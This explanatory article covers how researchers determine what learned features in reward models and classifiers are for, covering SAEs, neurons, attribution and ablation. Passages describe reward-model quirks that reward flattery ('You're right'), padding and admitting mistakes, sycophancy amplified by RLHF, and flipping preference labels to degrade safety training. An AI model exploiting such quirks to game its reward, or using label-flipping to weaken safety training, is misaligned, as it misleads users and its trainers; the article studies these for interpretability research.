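# Determining what learned features in reward models and classifiers are for

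## Reward models, classifiers and the features inside them

A classifier is a neural network that assigns inputs to categories, such as spam or not spam. A reward model is similar, but it takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. AI companies use these scores to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

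Reward models and classifiers both learn from human labels, many of them wrong, and nobody writes down the rules that the networks end up following. Training produces many internal features, each of which becomes active on something in the text, such as an apology or a web address. Researchers can locate these features and measure when they are active, but it is much less clear how to say what a feature is *for*, in the sense that the heart is for pumping blood. There are at least four sensible answers, and they can conflict for the same feature in the same network.

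### From labels to scores

To build a classifier, engineers collect examples, have people label them, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another) until the outputs match the labels. With two categories, the network outputs a probability p that the example belongs to one of them, say spam. The usual penalty, called cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is "spam" and −log(1 − p) when it is "not spam". If a filter gives a message a 0.9 chance of being spam, the penalty is 0.105 if the label is "spam" and 2.303 if it is "not spam". Training changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average penalty. Whether a message really was spam affects the penalty only through its label.

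A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. The language model's last layer converts its internal state into some 50,000 numbers, one for each entry in its vocabulary. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) describes how engineers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. The new layer, or head, usually works from the network's state at the final token (a word or piece of a word), by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a standard text classifier built on BERT, an older language model, has the same structure. Reward models differ from such classifiers mostly in the form of their labels.

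Those labels are comparisons. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark, so the training data consists of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one the rater chose. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects such choices to scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the derivation. Give each response a positive strength, and let the probability that A beats B be A's share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score r, that share becomes

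P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia. Response A is "Canberra", and response B is "Canberra" followed by an invented web address. The rater chooses A, and the model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model's probability for the rater's choice is σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73. The loss is about 0.31. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be log 2 ≈ 0.693, and if training widened the gap to 3, it would fall to about 0.05. If the rater had clicked on B by mistake, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31, and training would push B's score up and A's down.

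Other things equal, the strength of that push is proportional to 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.27 for the pair with the right label and 0.73 for the same pair with the wrong one. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are tied and rises towards 1 as the rejected response gets further ahead, so a label that contradicts a ranking the model has already learned pushes harder than a label on a pair with close scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the push as largest where the two scores are close, which is not quite right.

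The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and a negative score does not by itself mean a bad answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

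### The reward direction

In the common design the head does very little. If h is the list of numbers that makes up the network's final state (its activations), the score is

r = w·h + b.

The head multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, which cancels when two scores are compared. For example, suppose h has only two entries, w = (0.5, −1) and b = 0. Response A, with h = (2.4, 0), scores 1.2, and response B, with h = (2.4, 1), scores 0.2. B scores lower only because of its second entry, which has a negative weight.

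In real models, h and w have thousands of entries instead of two (4,096 in one widely used open reward model), but the geometry is the same. Researchers call the direction of w in activation space the reward direction. Moving h in this direction raises the score, and moving it the opposite way lowers it. Moving h at right angles to w doesn't change the score, so two responses can produce very different activations and still score the same.

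In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) bases every measurement on this arrow, w. The standard tools for looking inside language models all end by comparing a component against the vocabulary to see which next word it pushes towards. A reward model no longer has a vocabulary output, so the tools need a new endpoint, and w provides one. In some ways this makes the work simpler, because there is only one number to explain and the axis comes with the model.

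Some reward models do not apply a single vector directly to the language model's own state. ArmoRM, one of the two that Nadaf examined, has 19 objectives and weights them differently depending on the prompt. The reward model in *OR Else* passes the state of a frozen language model through a small extra network of about a million weights before the final sum. Even in the simple design, the formula is exact only at the last step. A feature in an earlier layer affects the score through every later step, so dividing the score among features is a separate problem.

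### What counts as a feature

One of the two main candidates for the unit of study is the neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines neurons as the hidden units of a network's MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers in a modern language model. Neurons are already part of the architecture, and anyone with access to the network can record a neuron's activation on a given input as a number.

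The other candidate is a direction in a layer's activations, usually one found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i, plus a constant vector.

Each d_i is a direction, fixed once the SAE is trained, and each f_i measures how strongly that direction is present in the current input. Here h can be the activations of any layer, not just the last. The SAE is trained to reconstruct h accurately while keeping nearly all of the f_i at zero, in the hope that each direction will stand for one recognisable thing. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary 16 times as large as the layer and keeps only the strongest features active. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, that means 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are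 active on any input. The paper then builds a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of these features. A feature that fires on calculations and programming received a positive weight, and one that fires on derogatory or offensive text received a negative weight.

Zhang and colleagues trained their SAE on ordinary web text and froze its encoder before preference training began. The preference labels could still change the layers beneath the SAE, but its dictionary had been learned before the labels were used. Riggs and Brinkmann's post similarly offers, as an unsubstantiated hypothesis, that most reward-model features come from the original language model and that preference training mainly puts them to use. If this is right, these features develop in at least two stages, and human labels play a part only in the later one.

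Researchers disagree about whether neurons or SAE features are the better unit, and nearly all of the evidence comes from language models and image models, not reward models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list three reasons the field moved away from neurons: a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Their experiments weaken all three, at least when neurons are judged by what they add to the output rather than by what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons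 have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, but warns that the figure depends on the threshold for "one thing". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. To keep their predictions almost intact, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. So the neurons may be individually readable but still too numerous to follow easily. The puzzle about purpose arises for either kind of unit, and "feature" will refer to both.

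### Where the labels come from

Paid annotators, often contractors or crowdworkers, produce most preference labels. Some of their mistakes are random label noise, such as clicking the right-hand answer when they meant to click the left-hand one. These slips don't depend on what the answers contain, and over many pairs they go in both directions about equally often.

Systematic label noise depends on some property of the example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a case in which a user states a misconception that the rater shares, and the rater prefers the answer that agrees with it to the one that corrects it. Raters who share a false belief tend to err in the same direction, so collecting more labels from them does not help. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that long spells of distressing annotation work are another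 source of systematic noise, because they shift what raters reward. They give a plan for testing this but have not yet measured the effect.

Systematic noise in preference labels is hard to establish. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at 2,500 training examples for a family of open reward models. Where only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. They may have been biased towards tidy-looking answers, or the answers with lists may have been better. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested three preference datasets, sampling up to 50,000 examples from each, and found no general preference among annotators for agreement with the user. Annotators did tend to prefer agreement where it was appropriate, for instance where the user's factual claim was valid. The paper adds that a model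 could still learn from these correct labels that agreement itself earns reward, so a feature that tracks the wrong thing does not prove that the labels were wrong.

### One feature and four answers

In a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, Riggs and Brinkmann found several features that fire on pieces of web addresses, such as the slash after ".com", and lower the score. A commenter on their post counted strings in the model's preference data and found that "https://" occurred only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred response in 199. A hypothetical reward model could have a similar feature even if its raters had nothing against links, because they disliked spam-like answers and, in the training data, those were usually the ones with links.

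A feature that fires on links and lowers reward could be said to be for four different things. It is for detecting links if we go by its response profile, the set of inputs on which it fires. It is for lowering reward if we go by its causal role, which is what it contributes to the output. It is for catching the spam-like answers that raters disliked if we go by its selected effect, the effect that explains why training produced or kept it. It is for judging quality if we go by the intended target, which is what the makers wanted the model to detect or reward.

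Now a user asks where to renew a passport, and a response links to the correct government site. The feature fires and lowers the score, so a vaguer response without a link scores higher. If the feature is for detecting links, it has worked perfectly. If it is for lowering reward, it has also worked, though its makers may never have wanted it to do that. If it is for catching spam-like answers, it has failed by producing a false positive. If it is for judging quality, it has failed more seriously, because marking down links is a poor way to judge quality when some links are useful.

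An engineer should refine a feature that has a reasonable function but performs it badly, perhaps by adding training pairs in which good answers contain links. If the feature instead performs the wrong function well, the engineer may need to remove it and recheck the labels from which the model learned it.

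## The view that a feature's job is what it responds to

The simplest way to decide what a feature is for is to look at what makes it fire. On this view, a feature that fires on links is for detecting links. Researchers usually label features this way, with a few example texts and a short description.

One attraction of this view is that response profiles are easy to record. An engineer can run text through the network and save the activations, without having to retrain or modify the network or see its training data. The method also needs no theory of purpose. Two people who disagree about whether a reward model should penalize links can still agree that a particular feature fires on them. And because the label predicts how the feature will respond to new text, it can be tested and found wrong.

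A feature's response profile also limits what its job can be. A feature that stays at zero on flattering answers adds nothing to their scores, so its job isn't to reward flattery.

### Writing and scoring a description

Researchers run a large body of text through the network and keep the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. A person or a language model reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "web addresses". Researchers then test the description on passages that weren't used to write it. A separate language model, the judge, sees only the description and the new passages, and predicts where the feature will fire.

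*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways to score those guesses. In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the judge predicts a number for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose a feature fires at 0, 0, 1, 6 and 0 on the tokens "try", "shop", ".com", "/" and "sale". A judge given the description "web addresses" might predict 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives a correlation of 0.30. Given "the slash after .com", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 5 and 0, which gives 0.99. The scores show that the second description is much better, although both would look reasonable to someone skimming the top examples.

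Simulation takes a lot of compute, and in 2024 another group introduced two tests that take less. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that contain a token on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. Researchers often report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the judge ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

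The general idea is older than language models that can write descriptions. Network Dissection, published in 2017 by David Bau and colleagues, labelled units in image classifiers using images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. It measured how far the region that activated each unit overlapped with each outlined concept, and gave the unit the label of the concept with the best overlap. This worked only for concepts that somebody had already outlined. A language model can propose any description, which removes that limit but makes the scoring step more important.

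Early results for neurons in language models were poor. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Recent results are much better. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each neuron. A judge given only a description could tell passages that fired the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and could write new text that fired it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

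A vague description can pass a comparison with random text, because most random text has nothing to do with web addresses or any other given subject. The paper's simulation test is harder to pass. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that the judge had simulated from the description. Where the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore captured much of what the rest of the network was using, at least for strong activations.

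Good descriptions also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons in open language models to detect harmful text without extra training, choosing the neurons partly by their descriptions and top passages. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

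### Finding safety features in a reward model

The fullest use of response profiles on reward models is in *SAFER*, by Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned two small language models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, into reward models on roughly 102,000 preference pairs about safety. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through each network. They used activations from general web text first, then from the last token of each sentence in the preference data.

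To find the features that mattered for safety, they compared activity on chosen and rejected responses. Let h⁺ be a feature's total activation over all the chosen responses and h⁻ its total over all the rejected ones. Its score is

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500 = 0.4. A feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only about 0.02, so C keeps rarely active features from reaching the top of the list by chance.

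OpenAI's GPT-4o then read examples for the features with the largest positive or negative scores and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. As a check, people rated 500 randomly chosen features on the same scale. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features rated 5, and counted a feature as safe if it fired more on chosen responses and unsafe if it fired more on rejected ones.

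The researchers used these features to give every preference pair a safety score. For each response, they added up the activations of the safe features, subtracted those of the unsafe features, and divided the result by the response's length. The pair's score was the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value. They then flipped the labels on the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. For comparison, they also flipped the labels on randomly chosen pairs and on pairs selected by the gap between the original model's two reward scores.

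| Labels flipped (5% of pairs) | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| Random pairs | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| Pairs selected by reward gap | 77.70 | 57.54 | 81.08 | 54.47 |
| Pairs selected by safety features | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |

Flipping the labels of the pairs selected by the features cut safety by about 20 points in both models and slightly raised chat scores. Flipping only 0.5% of the labels, around 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.11. Selecting pairs by reward gap also damaged safety, but it severely damaged ordinary chat as well. When GPT-4o-mini read and ranked the pairs instead, flipping 5% left safety at 91.89. Selecting by features therefore found something in the pairs that GPT-4o-mini missed.

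The researchers also tried to improve the data by deleting the pairs with the lowest safety scores. Deleting 4% worked best, raising safety from 92.30 to 94.20 in the smaller model and from 94.86 to 96.46 in the larger. These gains are harder to interpret because flipping 0.5% of labels at random, which should not help, raised the smaller model's safety score by 0.94. Differences of about a point may therefore be due to chance. But deleting pairs by safety features beat both other ways of selecting them at every rate tested, in both models.

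These experiments changed the data and left the features alone. They are good evidence that the response profiles identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, but they don't show how any one feature affects a score. To test that, Shi and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they multiplied the activation of feature 3389 by five. GPT-4o had linked this feature with refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence. The scores of the chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 over 20 safety pairs and 0.02 over 20 ordinary chat pairs. The increase on safety pairs is direct evidence that the feature affects reward. The result on chat pairs mostly confirms the response profile, because multiplying an activation of zero has no effect.

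A description can also fail to show whether a feature fires more on chosen or rejected responses. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, is described as responding to content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its score is +0.59, which means it fires more on the responses that raters chose, so the method counts it as safe. Feature 11702 has a human description about avoiding violence and promoting respect, but it fires more on rejected responses and counts as unsafe. A plausible explanation is that each feature responds to a topic that comes up in both harmful answers and refusals. GPT-4o's instructions gave "unsafe content or refusal" as an example of what deserved a 5, so a feature could get a high rating for either. The method used only the preference labels to classify features as safe or unsafe.

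A negative safety score can point to a labelling mistake, as in one pair of responses where the rater preferred advice on misusing someone's personal information to a warning against it. But another pair also received a negative score, though the rater's choice was surely right. The user had asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the rater chose a helpful answer about dark descriptions over a refusal to discuss poisoning anyone. At least some of the features seem to track refusal, which often goes with safety but isn't the same thing.

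### Clear descriptions of untrained networks

If a good description were enough to give a feature a job, features in a network that has learned nothing should not get good descriptions. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some of the random versions had each weight matrix replaced with noise of the same mean and variance, and another was the model before its first training step. A large language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

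In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control version scored near chance. In it, the researchers kept the trained weights but fed in fresh noise each time a token occurred, so the same token never had the same representation twice. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. A 2023 study of one-layer models had also found that the scores could separate trained networks from random ones, so the failure to separate them depends on model size.

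Random networks can produce describable features because they treat the same token consistently. If "https" always enters as the same list of numbers, even random weights will turn it into a fairly recognisable pattern that an SAE can find. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

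Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every SAE result with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. This is a good answer for the method, but it leaves a problem for the view. "Fires on https" may be true of a feature in a random network, but the network's predictions are useless, so it is hard to see what the feature could be *for*. A defender can reply that "job" means only what a feature reliably detects, and accept that random networks are full of features with jobs. This is consistent, but it means that a feature cannot do its job badly, because anything that makes it fire is part of its response profile and so never counts as a mistake.

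A high description score can't show whether preference training created a feature in a reward model, strengthened it or left it unchanged. Comparing the reward model with the language model it started from would be more useful.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer

A description can also predict a feature's activity for the wrong reason. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features for good reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. They used a public collection of attempts at reasoning problems, each with a numerical reward from reinforcement learning, and labelled 1,000 high-reward attempts as good reasoning and 1,000 low-reward attempts as bad. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the model's activations for these texts.

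The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when examples lie much closer to their own group than to the other. The score was 0.005 over all the features, so the good and bad attempts were thoroughly mixed. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers plotted the examples using only the features that individually separated the groups. Someone who saw only the second score might conclude that the SAE had found the model's reasoning features.

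Nagilla and colleagues then checked how well simple classifiers could separate the same texts without looking inside the model at all.

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases in the full text | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| The same, without digits | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
| The same, without answer formatting and structural cues | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| The same, without either | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
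| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer only | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

The word-based classifier scored 0.75 on texts held back from training. Of the good attempts, 99% had a boxed final answer and 100% had closed their reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones. The paper concludes that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution was complete.

The researchers also ran the same analysis with an SAE that others had trained on ordinary text, and it didn't separate the groups. Its silhouette score was 0.012 over all features and only 0.02 over the 50 features that differed most between the groups, and no single feature passed the selection threshold. So the 0.79 depended on training the SAE on these particular texts, and the researchers describe it as fitting the sample. They did not train an SAE on similar but unfiltered attempts, which would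 have shown whether filtering by reward made any difference.

The figures do not quite establish that completeness is the main explanation. The result for structural cues alone has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and removing such cues from the text barely changed the word-based result. Other differences in vocabulary must therefore explain part of that result. But the study does show that the separation alone does not justify calling these features reasoning features. The two features the researchers examined closely responded to mathematical symbols and, less clearly, to words such as "think", "formula" and "remember".

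Testing a description on new inputs does not solve this problem if the new inputs come from the same source. When good reasoning and finished answers nearly always occur together, the descriptions "good reasoning" and "finished answer" predict almost the same activations. To tell them apart, researchers need inputs that have one without the other, such as a complete solution with a bad argument or a good argument that stops before the end. The same applies to safety and refusal in Shi and colleagues' features, where the story with the poisoned atmosphere separates the two. A defender of response profiles can accept all of this, because it only requires choosing test inputs more carefully and still relies on responses alone.

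### Neurons or SAE features

A confusing response profile can become simple when a different unit is studied. This was a large part of the original case for SAEs, which Anthropic (2023) illustrated with a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that fired on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such mixtures was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If that is right, a neuron's response profile partly reflects which concepts happen to share that neuron, and an SAE is needed to separate them.

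Cammarata now thinks that the evidence for superposition in Inception v1 was misread. On this account, a neuron that seemed to detect both cat faces and car fronts was responding to a V shape they share. Cammarata also retrained the network with modern design improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures of responses to gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final response profile might think that detecting "iy" and detecting "do it yourself" were unrelated jobs.

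Some neurons seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things only because of the tool used to describe them. One neuron fired on text about the Titanic and seemed to fire on unrelated passages too, but Cammarata noticed that the next word in many of those passages was "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the words before each activation.

There are several reasons for caution. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article on the reaction to the essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. inneratom-ai has planned a study to test Cammarata's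 estimate that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job.

inneratom-ai has also found a measurement problem in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons out of many. Neurons in these groups look very selective, but only when the measurement is confined to tokens that the router sent them. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of what seemed to be a neuron's own response profile was therefore due to the sorting. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on which token it is.

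The answer may also differ between parts of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. This is partly because the stream needs compression much more, and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The argument rests on theory and toy models. If it is correct, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need something like an SAE for the stream. Studying reward models would then require both methods, because the final state projected onto the reward direction is part of the stream.

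There is now somewhat less pressure to settle this question. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted substantially from its long-term project of decomposing models into components to more immediate safety work.

The best evidence for neurons is a problem for the view that a feature's job is what it responds to. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the evangelist). The neuron's responses alone look like a typical muddle, and the automated description of when it fires doesn't help explain them. Tigges and colleagues also treat what a neuron computes within the network as more important than how similar the texts that activate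 it are. Both groups find neurons easier to understand than earlier researchers did, partly because they don't judge a neuron only by what it responds to.

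## The view that a feature's job is what it does to the output

On the second view of function, a feature's job is its causal effect on the output. The neuron that pushes a language model towards "John" in prompts about password cracking and about the fourth Gospel seems to have no clear job if we look only at its inputs, but its effect is simple. On this view, the link feature's job is to lower reward, and its response profile only describes when it does so.

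### A part's contribution to the whole

The best-known philosophical statement of this view is Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), which is about organs and machines. Cummins starts from something a whole system can do and asks how its parts make that possible. A worker on an assembly line can do many things, but the worker's function there is whatever we must mention to explain how the line makes its product. More exactly, the function of a part x in a system s is to do φ, relative to an explanation of how s can do ψ, if x can do φ in s and the explanation is a good one that relies partly on x's ability to do φ.

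For a reward model, the obvious choice of ψ is the ability to give higher scores to the responses that raters prefer. If a good explanation of this ability includes the fact that a certain feature lowers the score when a link appears, then the feature's function is to lower the score in that situation.

Earlier philosophers had assumed that a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins disagreed. He imagined a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when a building collapsed, and that local people then used as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to tell the time, but nobody put it there for that reason. If Cummins is right, researchers can work out what a feature is for without knowing how the network was trained. This is convenient because many people who study reward models download them and never see the full training history.

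### Splitting the score among features

The score is r = w·h + b, where w is the reward direction. If an SAE rewrites the final state as h ≈ Σ f_i d_i + c, where c is a constant vector, the score becomes

r ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·c + b.

Each feature contributes its activation, f_i, multiplied by w·d_i, the amount one unit of the feature moves the score. Researchers can calculate w·d_i for every feature without running any text through the network. The last two terms are the same for every response, so they cancel when researchers compare two scores.

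Suppose w = (0.5, −1), and b and c are zero. A user asks for the capital of Australia. Response A gives the right answer, and response B adds an invented web address. The SAE has three features.

| Feature | Direction d | w·d | Activation on A | Activation on B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains a link | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
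| Formal tone | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | | | | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The link feature accounts for the whole gap between the scores. The tone feature's direction is at right angles to w, so it has no effect on the score and, on the causal view, no job in producing it. A search based on response profiles might well pick it out anyway, because it fires four times as strongly on A as on B.

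The same algebra works for whole layers. The final state is the sum of the initial token representation and the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers, so Nadaf can split a reward score among those layers without an SAE. Nadaf also derives the split by SAE features, but leaves running that split on a real reward model to future work.

The feature-wise split has three weaknesses. SAEs never reconstruct the final state perfectly, so the features don't account for all of the score. Most networks also rescale the final state before the head reads it, and the formula treats this step as if it were part of w. And if the SAE reads an earlier layer, w·d_i captures only what the feature passes directly to the final state and misses what later layers compute from it, which may be most of what the feature does.

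### Measuring a contribution

For features in earlier layers, researchers usually estimate attribution from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as the feature's activation changes. If a feature is active at 2 and the score falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation, its attribution is −0.6. A single backward pass gives an estimate for every feature. The estimate can be wrong if the rate changes between 0 and 2, so a refinement called integrated gradients averages the rate at several points in that range.

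Ablation removes the feature, reruns the rest of the network on the same input and measures how much the score changes. This shows whether the score for that input depended on the feature, given everything else that was active.

In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activations with those from another input. Preference pairs suit this method because each contains two responses to the same prompt. Copying a component's activations from the rejected response into the run on the preferred one tests whether the component is needed to keep the score high. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the component is enough to raise the rejected response's score.

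Researchers can also add a feature's direction to the activations and measure how the score changes as they add more. This shows how the network would respond to more of the feature, even on inputs where the feature never fires, so the network may not normally use the effect being measured.

Adding a direction to the final state tests very little, because the result follows from the formula. Adding α units of a direction v changes the score by α(w·v). Nadaf tried this on the reward model Skywork with six directions meant to represent concepts such as agreement and hedging. The score changed linearly, and the slopes were all between 2.8 and 2.95 times the cosine of the angle between the direction and w. This is close to the constant ratio expected from the algebra for any direction.

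### Prompts that exploit a preference model

An early study of reward-model features, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, combined attribution with ablation. Riggs and Brinkmann trained SAEs on six layers of their 7-billion-parameter reward model, with about 32,000 features per layer. Ablating all of them would have taken too long, so they used attribution to shortlist 300 and then ablated those one at a time. They worked with the 2,000 preference pairs on which the model's two scores differed most. To check their findings, they wrote new prompts designed to change the score.

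One feature fired on "I don't know". Ablating it raised a preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there. In a test prompt where "I don't know" was the intended reply, that reply scored −7.19, lower than both a "yo mama" joke and the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France.

Other features raised the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about Paris raised its reward, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. The second addition also raised the reward on questions about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

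The ablated features usually accounted for only part of these effects. Removing three features lowered the reward for "You're right", but not to the level of a plain answer. Removing four features linked to "Thank you" and "No problem" returned the padded answer to its original score in only two of the phrasings tested. Answers with fake web addresses scored below an irrelevant fact, and removing the five strongest address features did not close that gap. With repeated text, removing one feature closed most of the gap, and removing a second, which fired on punctuation after the repetition, closed more. Averaged over five questions, these two ablations had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on the control answers.

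The edited prompts are good evidence that these phrases change the score, and the ablations are good evidence that the features account for some of that change. The rest could come from features in other layers, errors in the SAE or the edits themselves, since adding "Thank you" also makes an answer longer and changes its punctuation. Some features on the shortlist, such as those for film titles and famous names, never led to a prompt that worked.

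A reader of the post asked whether finding such quirks requires an SAE, since people at AI companies already find them by looking at high-scoring answers and editing them. Riggs replied that features help isolate an effect when an edit changes several things at once. This is a fair answer, but the study did not compare the two approaches. Riggs also acknowledged that the reward model was weak. Its training data were inconsistent, and it separated preferred from rejected responses poorly, so better reward models may have fewer crude features of this kind.

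### Switching off a bias

More recent studies test causal roles by trying to repair reward models. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a preference for formatted text. They had a language model write 500 answers with formatting such as headings and bold type, then strip out the formatting without changing the words. They chose the ten SAE features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with formatting, and set these to zero whenever a reward model scored an answer. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard section of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The features' responses to formatting had suggested which ones to test, and setting them to zero confirmed that they affected the models' choices.

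Ablating an SAE feature in this way involves encoding the activations, setting the feature to zero, and decoding the result. The decoded activations would differ from the originals even if nothing had been set to zero, because the SAE reconstructs them imperfectly. Sun and colleagues measured this reconstruction error separately and found that in the first ten layers it moved the score by between 0.65 and 1.14, depending on the layer. A one-point change after an ablation could therefore be due almost entirely to the SAE's error. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the ablated run with a reconstructed run that keeps the feature, instead of with the original run, or by subtracting only the feature's own direction from the original activations.

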